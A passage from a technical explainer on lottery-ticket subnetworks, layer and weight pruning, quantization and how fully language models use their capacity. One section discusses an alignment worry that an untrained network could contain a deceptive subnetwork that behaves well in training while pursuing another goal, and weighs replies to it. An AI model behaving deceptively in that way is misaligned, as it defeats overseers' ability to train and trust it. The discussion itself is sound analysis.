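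The main step of the proof replaces a single trained weight. Suppose the target multiplies an input x by 0.6, and a precision of 0.01 is enough. In the random network, x feeds a layer of hidden neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. If both weights of a hidden neuron are positive and their product is between 0.59 and 0.61, the neuron passes on roughly 0.6x whenever x is positive. About one neuron in 390 qualifies. A second neuron, with two negative weights and a similar product, does the same for negative x. With 2,000 hidden neurons, the chance of finding each kind is above 99%. One neuron of each kind is kept, the connections to the other 1,998 are deleted, and the process is repeated for every weight in the target.

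Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, extended the proof to attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on the others. An attention layer multiplies pairs of weight matrices, so suitable masks on two random matrices can reproduce the product of two trained ones without extra layers. In a synthetic test, the error shrank roughly as 0.8e^(−0.06n), where n is the width of the random layer, so it was about 0.04 at a width of 50 and 0.002 at 100. Their proof also covers whole transformers, the standard design for language models, but only without the normalization layers that real ones contain.

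### Counting the information in a mask

These results don't show that the random network already had the ability before the search found the subnetwork. Malach and colleagues' theorem holds for any target, so a wide enough random network almost certainly contains one subnetwork that labels pictures correctly and another that gets every label wrong. If containing a subnetwork counted as having its ability, the same untrained network would be both good at labeling pictures and always wrong, and it would also have the abilities of every other subnetwork inside it.

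The good subnetwork differs from the rest in which weights it keeps, and the information in that choice can be measured in bits. Replacing the weight of 0.6 required picking two neurons out of 2,000, which takes about 11 bits per neuron, or 22 in all. Writing down a number between −1 and 1 to the same precision takes fewer than seven bits. Picking the neurons takes at least as much information as the weight contains, so the random network does not remove the need to find the right weight.

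For a whole network of n weights, of which a fraction p stay, the number of bits needed to specify one mask is approximately

n [p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))]

Recording which half of 10 million weights to keep takes about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. Recording which 30% to keep of the 69 million weights in Ramanujan and colleagues' network takes about 61 million bits, or 7.6 megabytes, which is roughly three bits for every weight kept. Zhou and colleagues point out that such a network can be rebuilt from a file containing only the mask and the random seed (the number from which a computer generates the random weights). The seed contains no information about pictures, so everything the network has learned about them is in the mask.

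The 61 million bits are an upper limit on what the search learned, since many masks would probably work about equally well and the search needed only one of them. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, deal with this by counting only the information that the mask shares with the training data. Their effective parameter count is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

p_eff ≈ I(m; D) + E‖m‖₀

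where I(m; D) is the information that the mask m and the data D have in common and E‖m‖₀ is the average number of weights kept. By this measure, a lottery ticket is larger than it looks. Two networks can keep equally many weights and still differ greatly in capacity if training chose one mask and chance chose the other.

This would explain why lottery tickets exist but nobody has found a quick way to pick them. Kumar and colleagues describe earlier comparisons in which popular methods for pruning a network before training barely beat random deletion, and did much worse than deleting the smallest weights after training. Their own theorem suggests that finding lottery tickets quickly is hard, but it doesn't prove that every quick method must fail, because it applies only to networks that fit their training data so closely that they also fit some of its noise. Separately, Malach and colleagues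 show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find the best subnetwork for every task, because such an algorithm would also solve a network training problem known to be hard.

The language models that improved so much when researchers adjusted only 100 parameters had presumably learned most of the skill in pretraining. A random network has not been trained on any data, so any task-specific ability it has after masking must come from the mask. The learning happened during the search for that mask, which means the random network had spare capacity rather than latent capability.

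### Did the ability, or the goal, exist from the start?

Some writers on AI alignment have drawn a stronger conclusion from these experiments. In *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, johnswentworth credits Daniel Kokotajlo with the description that some subnetwork is "already decent at the task" while the weights are still random, and that training reinforces it and dampens all the others. On this account, training selects an existing ability instead of building a new one.

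This combines two claims. The first is that a decent subnetwork exists at the start, which is true of large enough networks but equally true for every other task. The second is that training finds and reinforces this particular subnetwork, which is close to what Frankle and Carbin called the lottery ticket conjecture and said they had not tested. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* makes the same distinction, noting that good subnetworks may exist at the start without training finding or focusing on them.

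The most direct evidence for a head start comes from very small networks. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) studies models simple enough to show how each one represents the features of its task. In these models, the starting values of a winning ticket are close to the representations that the network later learns. The ticket still has to be trained, and nobody knows whether winning tickets in large language models also start close to what the network learns.

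The stakes are higher if an untrained network can already contain a goal. *Parsing Abram on Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, a summary of an essay by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, discusses the lottery ticket hypothesis alongside the question of whether the language model GPT-3 is deceptive. The worry is that a random network may contain a subnetwork that would behave well in training while pursuing some other end. If it scores as well as the honest subnetworks, training would not select against it. A safety method that only keeps an honest network honest would then fail, because the network was not entirely honest at the start.

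One reply is that honest subnetworks might greatly outnumber the deceptive one and so determine how the whole network behaves. Another is that the subnetwork may not be deceptive at first but become so through training. The second reply fits Frankle and Carbin's results better, since their tickets have to learn the task and their weights change a lot during training. The counting argument weakens the worry further. A large random network contains a deceptive subnetwork in the same sense that it contains a chess player, and finding either one takes a great deal of information. The worry therefore depends on whether training supplies that information, which lottery ticket experiments have not tested for deception.

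Another version of the idea defines tickets as functions rather than subnetworks. They are the functions a network can reach through small changes to its starting weights, and on this view training mostly chooses among them. This version is harder to refute by counting masks, but it still needs evidence that the functions that matter are within reach when training starts. That is uncertain for the larger image classifiers, which settled on a solution only after some training.

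### Tickets in language models

Otsuka and colleagues used text from Wikipedia to run Ramanujan and colleagues' search on random networks with the design of GPT-2, an early language model. The subnetworks they found predicted text nearly as well as trained models, provided that some of the random weights in the attention layers were about 2.8 times their usual size, as the proof had suggested. The counting argument again implies that the knowledge of English came from the text used in the search, not from the random weights.

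Other recent work starts from trained language models and uses "ticket" more loosely. In *Small LLMs* (2026), models with individual weights pruned after pretraining kept an advantage over equivalents trained from scratch, even when those equivalents were trained on the full budget of 250 billion tokens. The paper suggests the lottery ticket hypothesis as a possible reason. However, the surviving weights kept their pretrained values, so the advantage may come from what they had already learned rather than from a lucky initialization.

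*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Only about 5% to 30% of the weights had changed by more than 0.00001. When the researchers returned to the earlier model and trained only those weights, they got almost the same final model. It averaged 72.2% on mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% for the version in which every weight could change. Different random seeds also led to overlapping sets of weights, with about 60% of one set reappearing in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Unlike Frankle and Carbin, the researchers kept the remaining weights in the network, where they still contributed to its output.

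The choice of which weights to train may hardly matter. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained a random 1% of the weights in small Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning and froze the rest. They tried 20 random masks with almost no overlap, and nearly all matched or outperformed training every weight on tests of mathematics and sorting. Performance collapsed only when they trained around 0.01% of the weights or fewer, but training a small subset also failed outright more often.

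Adewuyi and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model contains many winning tickets. Their experiment shows that training any one of many small sets of weights can adapt a pretrained network to a task, but it doesn't show that any of those sets could do the task alone. The masks were random, so they contained no information about mathematics. The Qwen models' knowledge is in the pretrained weights, most of which stayed frozen, and in the changes to the few that were trained. In the untrained networks that Ramanujan and colleagues studied, by contrast, the masks contained all the information about images.

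## Language models with layers and weights removed

Deleting weights is a more direct way than freezing them to test whether a language model needs them. Researchers have removed up to half the layers of some models with little effect on certain scores. The same deletions reduce performance much more on other tests. Deep layers also seem easy to remove partly because of how developers build and train the models.

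### Choosing a block of layers to delete

In a transformer, every token has a vector, a list of numbers that passes through the layers in turn. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

Here xₗ is the vector that enters layer l, and fₗ is that layer's computation. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Deleting a layer removes its contribution and changes the input to every later layer. Both effects are small if the layer barely changes the vector.

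Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for blocks of layers with this property. Their measure, the angular distance, compares the vector that enters a block of n layers with the vector that leaves it:

d(xₗ, xₗ₊ₙ) = (1/π) arccos( xₗ · xₗ₊ₙ / (‖xₗ‖ ‖xₗ₊ₙ‖) )

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they point in opposite directions. The procedure has four steps:

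1. Choose how many layers, n, to delete.
2. Measure the angular distance across every possible block of n consecutive layers, using the last token of each of many text samples.
3. Delete the block with the smallest distance, and connect the layers on either side of it.
4. Repair the damage with a little fine-tuning, which Gromov and colleagues call healing.

To heal the pruned model, the researchers froze its existing weights and trained a small number of added ones on 164 or 328 million tokens of ordinary web text. Each experiment ran on a single GPU.

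### Where the scores collapse

Gromov and colleagues pruned seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights and 32 to 80 layers. As they removed more layers, scores on the MMLU exam stayed nearly flat and then dropped abruptly to about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The drop came after they had removed about 45% to 55% of the layers in Meta's Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Microsoft's Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Scores on a test of yes-or-no questions about short texts followed the same pattern.

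The best blocks to delete were usually deep in the network, close to the output, though the last layer was essential. Gromov and colleagues therefore tried a simpler rule: delete the deepest layers except the last. This worked badly without healing, but with it the rule did almost as well as choosing the block by angular distance. They conclude that healing repairs the connection between the layers on either side of the gap and does not teach the model new knowledge.

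Next-token loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. After healing, this loss rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, with no jump at the point where MMLU scores collapsed. So the layers that seemed useless on MMLU had been improving the model's predictions. Loss was also a poor guide to MMLU scores, since a healed model just past the collapse predicted web text almost as well as one just before it.

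Llama-2-70B lost accuracy from the first deletions on two other tests, GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. To test whether pruning does its damage when a model has to write many tokens before answering, Gromov and colleagues had the pruned models write out their reasoning on MMLU. The scores again stayed flat over a wide range of pruning. The length of the answer therefore doesn't seem to explain the damage, although writing out the reasoning had already lowered the unpruned model's score from about 69% to 43%.

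### Do language models use their depth?

Gromov and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat scores. Pretraining may fail to make good use of the deeper layers, or the shallow layers may hold the knowledge that question-answering tests require. Only underuse of the deeper layers would suggest headroom. If those layers instead do work that MMLU doesn't test, pruning them removes an ability without lowering the score. The math results suggest this is happening, but both explanations could be true.

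Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found direct signs of underuse. In Llama 3.1 70B, the amount each layer added, relative to the size of the residual stream, dropped sharply near the middle of the network. When they skipped a single layer in the second half, the computations of later layers changed little, and the processing of later tokens hardly changed at all. But the prediction of the current token changed about as much as when they skipped an earlier layer. The deeper layers seem to refine the probabilities for the next token, mostly independently of one another, instead of computing intermediate results for other layers to use.

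This may explain why deleting them harms arithmetic before it harms MMLU. A model can answer a multiple-choice question with fairly rough probabilities because it only has to rank the right letter above three others, while a single wrong digit can ruin a math solution.

If a model solves problems by building each step on the previous one, it should use more of its layers on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of math problems, or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. They used only 20 examples at each level, so they could have missed a small effect. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extended the comparison to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, including versions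 trained for long reasoning, and found that models underused their layers across sizes, training methods and tasks.

Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models still generally performed better among 132 open models, even after controlling for other measures of scale. To see what the extra layers do, they trained linear maps to predict the internal vectors of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-weight one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) found that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because similar layers average out one another's errors. If so, the layers resemble the cloned neurons of wide image classifiers, which are useful together even though the network can do without any one of them.

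Whether a model uses its depth depends on how it was trained. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on math problems alone, the models used more layers for later steps of a calculation. Fine-tuning a Llama model did not produce this change in most of the examples they examined. If the deep layers of a finished language model could do more complex computation, light training may not be enough to make them do it.

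### The curse of depth and its repair

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, trace the weakness of deep layers to layer normalization, an operation that rescales a vector to a standard size. Most current language models use a design called Pre-LN, which normalizes the vector before each computation but adds the result to the unnormalized stream:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(LN(xₗ))

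The stream therefore grows from layer to layer, while the input to each computation stays the same size. Suppose the stream starts with length 1 and every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The first layer turns the stream by 45 degrees, an angular distance of 0.25. After 99 layers the stream has length 10, so the hundredth layer turns it by less than 6 degrees, a distance of about 0.03. Judged by angular distance, the hundredth layer looks far more removable than the first, although both add vectors of the same length.

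Training could compensate by making the weights of deep layers larger, but Csordás and colleagues point out that most developers use weight decay, which discourages large weights. Sun and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the variance of the stream (roughly its squared size) grows at least in proportion to depth and at most exponentially. If the growth is exponential, very deep layers pass their input through almost unchanged.

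To isolate the cause, the researchers trained two 130-million-weight models that differed only in where they normalized. In the Pre-LN model, removing almost any single layer after the first had little effect. In the Post-LN model, which normalizes the stream after each addition, the early layers were dispensable and the late ones were important. Where a model normalizes, which is decided before training, therefore partly determines which layers an engineer can safely delete.

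Their repair, LayerNorm Scaling, divides the normalized vector in layer l by √l. In the 130-million-weight model, this reduced the variance at the last layer from about 175 to about 25. Language models trained this way made better predictions at every size tested:

| Model | Training tokens | Measure | Pre-LN | With scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million weights | 3.9 billion | Perplexity | 21.92 | 20.35 |
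| 1 billion weights | 8.9 billion | Perplexity | 17.02 | 15.71 |
| 7 billion weights | 20 billion | Loss | 2.69 | 2.50 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. The largest model's improvement means the typical probability (geometric mean) of the correct token rose from 6.8% to 8.2%. After fine-tuning, the 1-billion-weight model averaged 44.9% on seven question-answering tests, compared with 43.0% for the Pre-LN version.

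An older technique that starts some weights at smaller values already achieved part of this gain. It lowered the perplexity of the 250-million-weight model to 20.98, and LayerNorm Scaling's result was only 0.63 lower. Sun and colleagues also trained their largest model on only 20 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro received, so the advantage might shrink or grow in a longer run.

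Whether the gain comes from better use of deep layers is also uncertain. In Sun and colleagues' small model, removing a deep layer did more harm with LayerNorm Scaling, as their explanation predicts. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that LayerNorm Scaling did not improve the use of depth on three diagnostics, and found some evidence that it moved computation toward earlier layers. Models that started shallow and gained layers during training used their depth more. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that LayerNorm Scaling performs worse once models exceed 96 layers, while its own method has the lowest loss at every depth up to 512. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) modified Post-LN so that it trains reliably beyond 1,000 layers, and it outperformed Pre-LN at every depth from 64 to 1,024.

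These results support the view that common designs waste some depth. But Sun and colleagues got their gains by training new models from scratch. This shows that a network of a given size could have learned more, not that a finished model contains hidden skills. A developer would need another pretraining run to get the same benefit, so the curse of depth is poor evidence that ability could rise suddenly without one.

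### Small weights and harder questions

Engineers can also delete individual weights throughout a language model. SparseGPT and Wanda, two methods from 2023, do this without retraining. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and deletes the weights with the lowest products, so it can keep a small weight whose input is large. SparseGPT uses curvature to choose which weights to delete, as Optimal Brain Damage did, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion.

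By 2024, such methods could usually remove about half of a large model's weights before performance collapsed. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) still give 50% as the usual limit in *From LLMs to LRMs*. They add that Nvidia's graphics chips typically need more than 90% of the weights to be zero before scattered deletions save any time, so they studied removing whole layers and neurons.

Even well below 50%, the harm from pruning depends on the task. In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) proposed that a language model's smallest weights hold knowledge needed for difficult tasks. They named the idea after stretches of the genome that biologists once thought useless. They tested it by varying task difficulty, for example by changing the number of answer options, the length of the text containing the answer or the number of worked examples in the prompt.

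On the easiest version of MMLU, with five worked examples, the 7-billion-weight model Vicuna could lose up to 14% of its weights, smallest first, without a drop in score, but it could not do so without the examples. Across the experiments, deleting more weights generally did greater relative damage to performance on harder versions of a task. The pruning methods SparseGPT and Wanda also tended to preserve performance better on easy tasks than on hard ones.

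Part of this pattern may come from how Yin and colleagues measured the drop, as a share of the original score. Guessing gives 50% on questions with two options and 25% on questions with four. A model that falls from 80% to guessing on two options loses 38% of its score, while one that falls from 60% to guessing on four loses 58%. This objection doesn't apply to the tests in which the model had to find or recall an answer without a list of options.

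In another experiment, Yin and colleagues tested whether the small weights mattered because of their pretrained values or because they could still be trained. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, in four ways: training all the weights, freezing the smallest ones at their pretrained values, deleting the smallest ones permanently, or deleting them and letting them grow back during training. The two versions that kept the pretrained values did better than the two that deleted them. Freezing 90% of the weights did not hurt performance on three easier tasks, and the model tolerated freezing up to 70% on harder ones.

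The small weights did not need to change during fine-tuning, but their existing values were useful. Yin and colleagues call the damage from deleting them irreversible, but they showed only that fine-tuning on the task did not undo it; longer training on the original pretraining text might have. Either way, the experiment contradicts the idea that a weight close to zero must be unused and free for new learning.

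### Pruning models that reason at length

Reasoning models write a long step-by-step solution before they answer, and pruning can affect them severely. Ding and colleagues prepared two 8-billion-weight models from the same Llama-3.1 base, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason. They pruned each model with several methods and retrained it on data similar to its original training data, which preserved its abilities better than retraining on general web text. They tested the instruction model on classification and on generation tasks, such as writing short programs, and the reasoning model on difficult math, science and coding problems.

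| Removed | Average loss on classification | On generation | On reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as whole layers | 10% | 23% | 44% |
| 20%, by narrowing layers | 13% | 22% | 50% |
| 40%, as whole layers | 25% | 56% | 85% |
| 40%, by narrowing layers | 31% | 42% | 78% |

The losses are relative to the original score and averaged over several pruning methods. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the reasoning model solved 20% of the problems before pruning and at most 3.3% with a fifth of its layers removed.

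These figures overstate the effect of the task, because the reasoning scores come from a different model. Scores on many of the classification tests also can't fall far below what guessing would earn. Still, the reasoning model lost almost half its performance at a level of pruning that might look acceptable on common benchmarks.

The contrast was even greater for SkipGPT, which keeps all the weights but trains a router to skip parts of the network for each token. With 60% skipped, the instruction model kept about 97% of its classification score and 96% of its generation score. The reasoning model lost 92% of its score with only 20% skipped, and its output became repetitive and incoherent. Ding and colleagues link this failure to the router's training, which reached a much higher loss than training with a less flexible skipping method. The result may therefore reflect the difficulty of training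 such a router more than the number of layers reasoning requires.

An accuracy score can also hide damage to the model's output. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, removed neurons from Qwen2.5 models specialized in math or code, starting with those whose activity rose least on the model's specialty compared with unrelated questions and conversation. After losing 20% of its feed-forward neurons, the 7-billion-weight math model still scored 85.7% on GSM8K, down from 94.5%. But it failed to end its answer properly, often repeating itself, on 27.5% of the problems, up from 0.45%. With 30% removed, this happened on nearly every problem, yet accuracy was still 68.7% because the model often gave the right answer before it began repeating itself.

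Siam and colleagues found that performance depended more on which neurons they removed than on how many. Deleting the roughly 10% most specific to the task destroyed performance, while deleting the least specific 10% lowered the math model's score by only about two points. A model can therefore be highly prunable and still fail when it loses a small set of neurons. The least task-specific neurons were also the most active on other kinds of text, so the math score is weak evidence of what else the model lost when they were deleted.

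Deleting experts from a mixture-of-experts model would raise the same problem. Removing half of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's experts would almost halve the memory it needs but hardly change the computation per token, since the router would still pick six. An expert that the router seldom picks for math problems might be important for another subject.

### How much can retraining restore?

Fine-tuning can repair much of the harm to reasoning. When Siam and colleagues retrained the math model that had lost 35% of its neurons, its score rose from 57.9% to 73.8%, still far below the original. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Gradually Compacting Large Language Models for Reasoning Like a Boiling Frog*, did better by alternating many small rounds of pruning and training:

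| Model | Original GSM8K score | After gradual pruning | After pruning all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, 8 to 5 billion weights | 54.7% | 52.5% | 44.6% |
| Gemma2, 9 to 5 billion weights | 70.0% | 70.6% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 to 5 billion weights | 85.7% | 84.9% | 0% |

The rounds of training took 12 to 64 hours on four or eight high-end graphics chips. Zhao and colleagues retrained the first two models on worked math solutions and the third with reinforcement learning. They gave the same kind of training to the models they pruned all at once.

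This seems to conflict with Ding and colleagues' finding that a reasoning model loses almost half its performance when 20% of it is removed. But GSM8K is much easier than AIME, and Zhao and colleagues pruned gradually, using training data drawn from a pool of more than a million math problems. They also deleted the neurons that responded least to math. On a programming test, which was less similar to that data, the smaller Llama model's score fell from 50% to 45%.

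The comparison also favors the pruned models, because the originals in the table did not receive the extra math training. Zhao and colleagues pruned a Qwen model from 7 billion weights to 5 billion, retrained it on worked solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning. The last step raised its score on a harder math test from 15.8% to 34.2%, compared with 26.1% for the original. Without the same training for the original, these scores can't show whether deleting the weights reduced performance.

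## Language models stored in four bits per weight

Besides deleting a language model's weights, engineers can quantize them, which means storing each one in fewer bits. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes four-bit versions of Google's Gemma 4 models, and versions for phones that mix two-bit and four-bit weights. A model that works almost as well at a quarter of its original size may have had unused capacity, depending partly on how long its developers trained it.

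### Rounding weights to a grid

The simplest method divides each weight by a step size, rounds the result to a whole number and stores only that number. Four bits can represent the whole numbers from −8 to 7. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, choose the step so that the largest weight lands on the end of the range:

step = max|w| / 7

stored number = round(w / step)

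For the weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04, the step is 0.1 and the stored numbers are 7, −3, 1 and 0. Multiplying these by the step gives 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. No weight changes by more than 0.04, but the smallest becomes 0, so coarse rounding also prunes some weights.

Adding a fifth weight of 7.0 increases the step to 1. The weight of 0.70 then rounds to 1 and the other three small weights round to 0, so this one outlier removes most of the information in the other four.

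The usual remedies, according to Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, are to handle outliers separately and to split the weights into groups of about 128, each with its own step. A 16-bit step for every 128 weights adds only an eighth of a bit per weight. Popular methods such as GPTQ and AWQ also run sample text through the model and try to preserve each layer's output instead of the weights themselves. They aim to keep

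‖XWᵀ − XŴᵀ‖

small, where X is the layer's input, W the original weights and Ŵ the rounded ones. A large rounding error is then acceptable if it falls on a weight whose input is usually close to zero.

### Where four bits are enough

Reasoning models, which pruning can damage severely, are also a hard test for quantization. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) recommends two settings as lossless: eight bits for both the weights and the activations (the numbers passing between layers), or four bits for the weights and 16 for the activations. It also found that quantization does more damage on harder tasks and in models trained with reinforcement learning.

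*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports these results for a model with 7 billion weights:

| Weights stored in | GSM8K score | AIME score | Tokens written per AIME problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 91.1% | 45.6% | 12,700 |
| 4 bits, with GPTQ | 91.1% | 45.6% | 14,300 |
| 4 bits, with AWQ | 90.6% | 43.3% | 14,400 |
| 3 bits, with GPTQ | 90.1% | 30.0% | 17,000 |
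| 3 bits, with AWQ | 90.4% | 30.0% | 16,100 |

At three bits, the model lost at most one point on grade-school problems but a third of its score on competition mathematics. It also wrote about 30% more tokens per competition problem, which offsets part of the saving. Small differences in these scores are weak evidence of a change in ability. The four-bit GPTQ version scored eight points higher than the original on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, although rounding the weights is unlikely to have improved the model's knowledge of science.

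In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a reasoning model called L1 did significantly worse at four bits on AIME, GPQA and law school admission questions, however long it reasoned. The researchers used eight bits for the rest of their study. Eight-bit storage sped up another model, which has 8 billion weights, from 23 to 37 tokens per second on AIME problems.

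Some of the damage comes from the rounding method. *CodeQuant2* (2026) compares two methods on Qwen3-8B, both with four-bit weights and eight-bit activations. The model solved 52.1% of the 2025 AIME problems with the older method and 61.3% with the newer one, which handles outliers better. A poor score at four bits therefore doesn't prove that the model needs more than four. Rounding still does much less damage than removing layers. When Ding and colleagues removed a fifth of their reasoning model's layers, its AIME score fell almost to zero.

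### Longer training, more fragile weights

Why do some models tolerate rounding better than others? Kumar and colleagues trained language models with 30 to 220 million weights on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, then quantized them. They found that rounding raised the next-token loss by about

δ = C × (D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−P/0.59)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights, P the number of bits per weight after rounding and C a constant. Doubling the training data multiplies the damage by 1.4. Doubling the number of weights cuts it by about a fifth, and taking away one bit multiplies it by 5.4.

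As training continues, the original model's loss falls more and more slowly while the damage from rounding keeps growing, so beyond some amount of data, more training makes the quantized model worse. Under the formula, each extra bit multiplies that amount of data by about five, which puts it out of reach at eight bits. For models trained on well over 1,000 tokens per weight, Kumar and colleagues expect the effect to become noticeable at around five bits. They warn that the fitted numbers depend on the architecture and data, and they consider the trends their main finding.

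Ouyang and colleagues found almost the same trends with larger models in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024). They quantized more than 1,500 copies of models from the open Pythia family, saved throughout training and ranging from 160 million to 12 billion weights. In their formula, doubling the data also multiplies the damage by 1.4, and going from four bits to three multiplies it by 4.9. Three-bit rounding hardly affected the largest model until it had been trained on about 100 billion tokens, while smaller models were damaged sooner and more severely.

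Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a network early in training tolerates rounding because its weights are still changing a great deal, so it has to work with imprecise weights anyway. Late in training, the changes are often in the third or fourth decimal place, and rounding erases them. They therefore propose using the damage from rounding to measure how fully a model has been trained. A model that loses almost nothing at low precision is probably undertrained, meaning it has seen too little data for its size. They estimate that a model with 70 billion weights would need more than 17 trillion training tokens before four-bit rounding lowered the typical probability of the correct token by about 18%, and that one with 405 billion weights would need nearly 50 trillion.

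On this account, easy compression is a sign that a model's weights have spare capacity in their unused decimal places, but not that the model has latent capability.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues dispute this use of rounding damage as a gauge. They measured the damage throughout the training of six families of open models, which had up to 32 billion weights and were trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training, and this seemed to affect the damage far more than the amount of data did. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the damage stayed roughly level for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply as the rate fell.

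In a controlled test, they trained a model with 160 million weights and lowered its learning rate after different amounts of data, up to 100 billion tokens. The damage at the end was similar each time. When they repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment with this schedule, the damage grew more slowly with data in a 70-million-weight model and did not grow in a 160-million-weight one. Kumar and colleagues had tried a second schedule and still found growth, but only in their smallest model.

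The likely mechanism is curvature, the quantity that Optimal Brain Damage used to decide which weights to delete. As the learning rate falls, the network settles where the loss curves more sharply, so the same rounding error raises the loss more. A higher learning rate, or averaging several saved copies of the model, reduced the damage, sometimes without raising the original model's loss. Two models can therefore have learned the same amount but tolerate rounding very differently. Little damage from rounding is at best weak evidence of undertraining, and counting the training tokens is a more direct check.

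### Chinchilla and the undertrained giants

The largest language models of 2020 and 2021 were trained on far too little text for their size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They concluded that the best way to use a larger computing budget is to increase the number of weights and the number of training tokens in equal proportion.

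To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion weights. Chinchilla had a quarter as many weights and was trained on more than four times as much text. It outperformed Gopher, GPT-3 and two other large models on a wide range of tests. On MMLU it scored 67.5%, over seven points more than Gopher.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ratio of tokens to weights for these older models, and the research organization Epoch AI has compiled it for later ones in *training tokens per parameter*:

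| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (2024) | 33 billion | 18 trillion | 554 |

Gopher is the clearest historical case of a large network with spare capacity. More text would have improved it, and a model a quarter of its size could outperform it. But as with the repairs for the curse of depth, the evidence came from training a new model from scratch, with about as much compute as Gopher used.

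Developers have since deliberately gone far past Chinchilla's ratio, because a small model trained for longer takes less compute to run. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that training data per active weight (a weight used for a given token) had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and found that recent open models were at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on only 21 tokens for each of its 1.6 trillion weights, but 673 for each of its 49 billion active weights.

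The ideal ratio is not fixed at 20. *on ai scaling*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, puts it at 37 for Llama 3 405B, and about six times higher for a mixture-of-experts model that uses one weight in 32 for each token. DeepSeek's 673 is well above both. The old diagnosis of undertraining therefore doesn't apply to current open models. "Overtrained" means that a larger model would have reached a lower loss for the same training budget. The smaller model isn't necessarily full, and may still improve with more data.

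### How many bits a weight can hold

Another approach is to measure how much information a network can store and compare that with the size of its file. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, did this with biographies of invented people. They gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Specifying these facts and a random pronoun takes 47.6 bits per person. They trained models from scratch on the biographies, then used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

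After seeing every fact 1,000 times, models of many shapes and sizes stored about two bits of knowledge per weight. They could also use what they had memorized. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they could answer similar questions about the other half. Models that saw each fact only 100 times stored one bit per weight. They had room for more facts but needed further training to store them.

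In the same experiment, a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts per layer used only 8.8% of its weights for each token. An ordinary model stored just 1.3 times as much per weight, so the weights that were inactive on a given token were storing facts too.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, removed meaning from the test altogether. They trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random token from that vocabulary carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704. There are no patterns to learn, so a model can predict a string better than chance only by memorizing it. The number of bits memorized is the total information in the data minus what is still needed to encode the data with the model's help:

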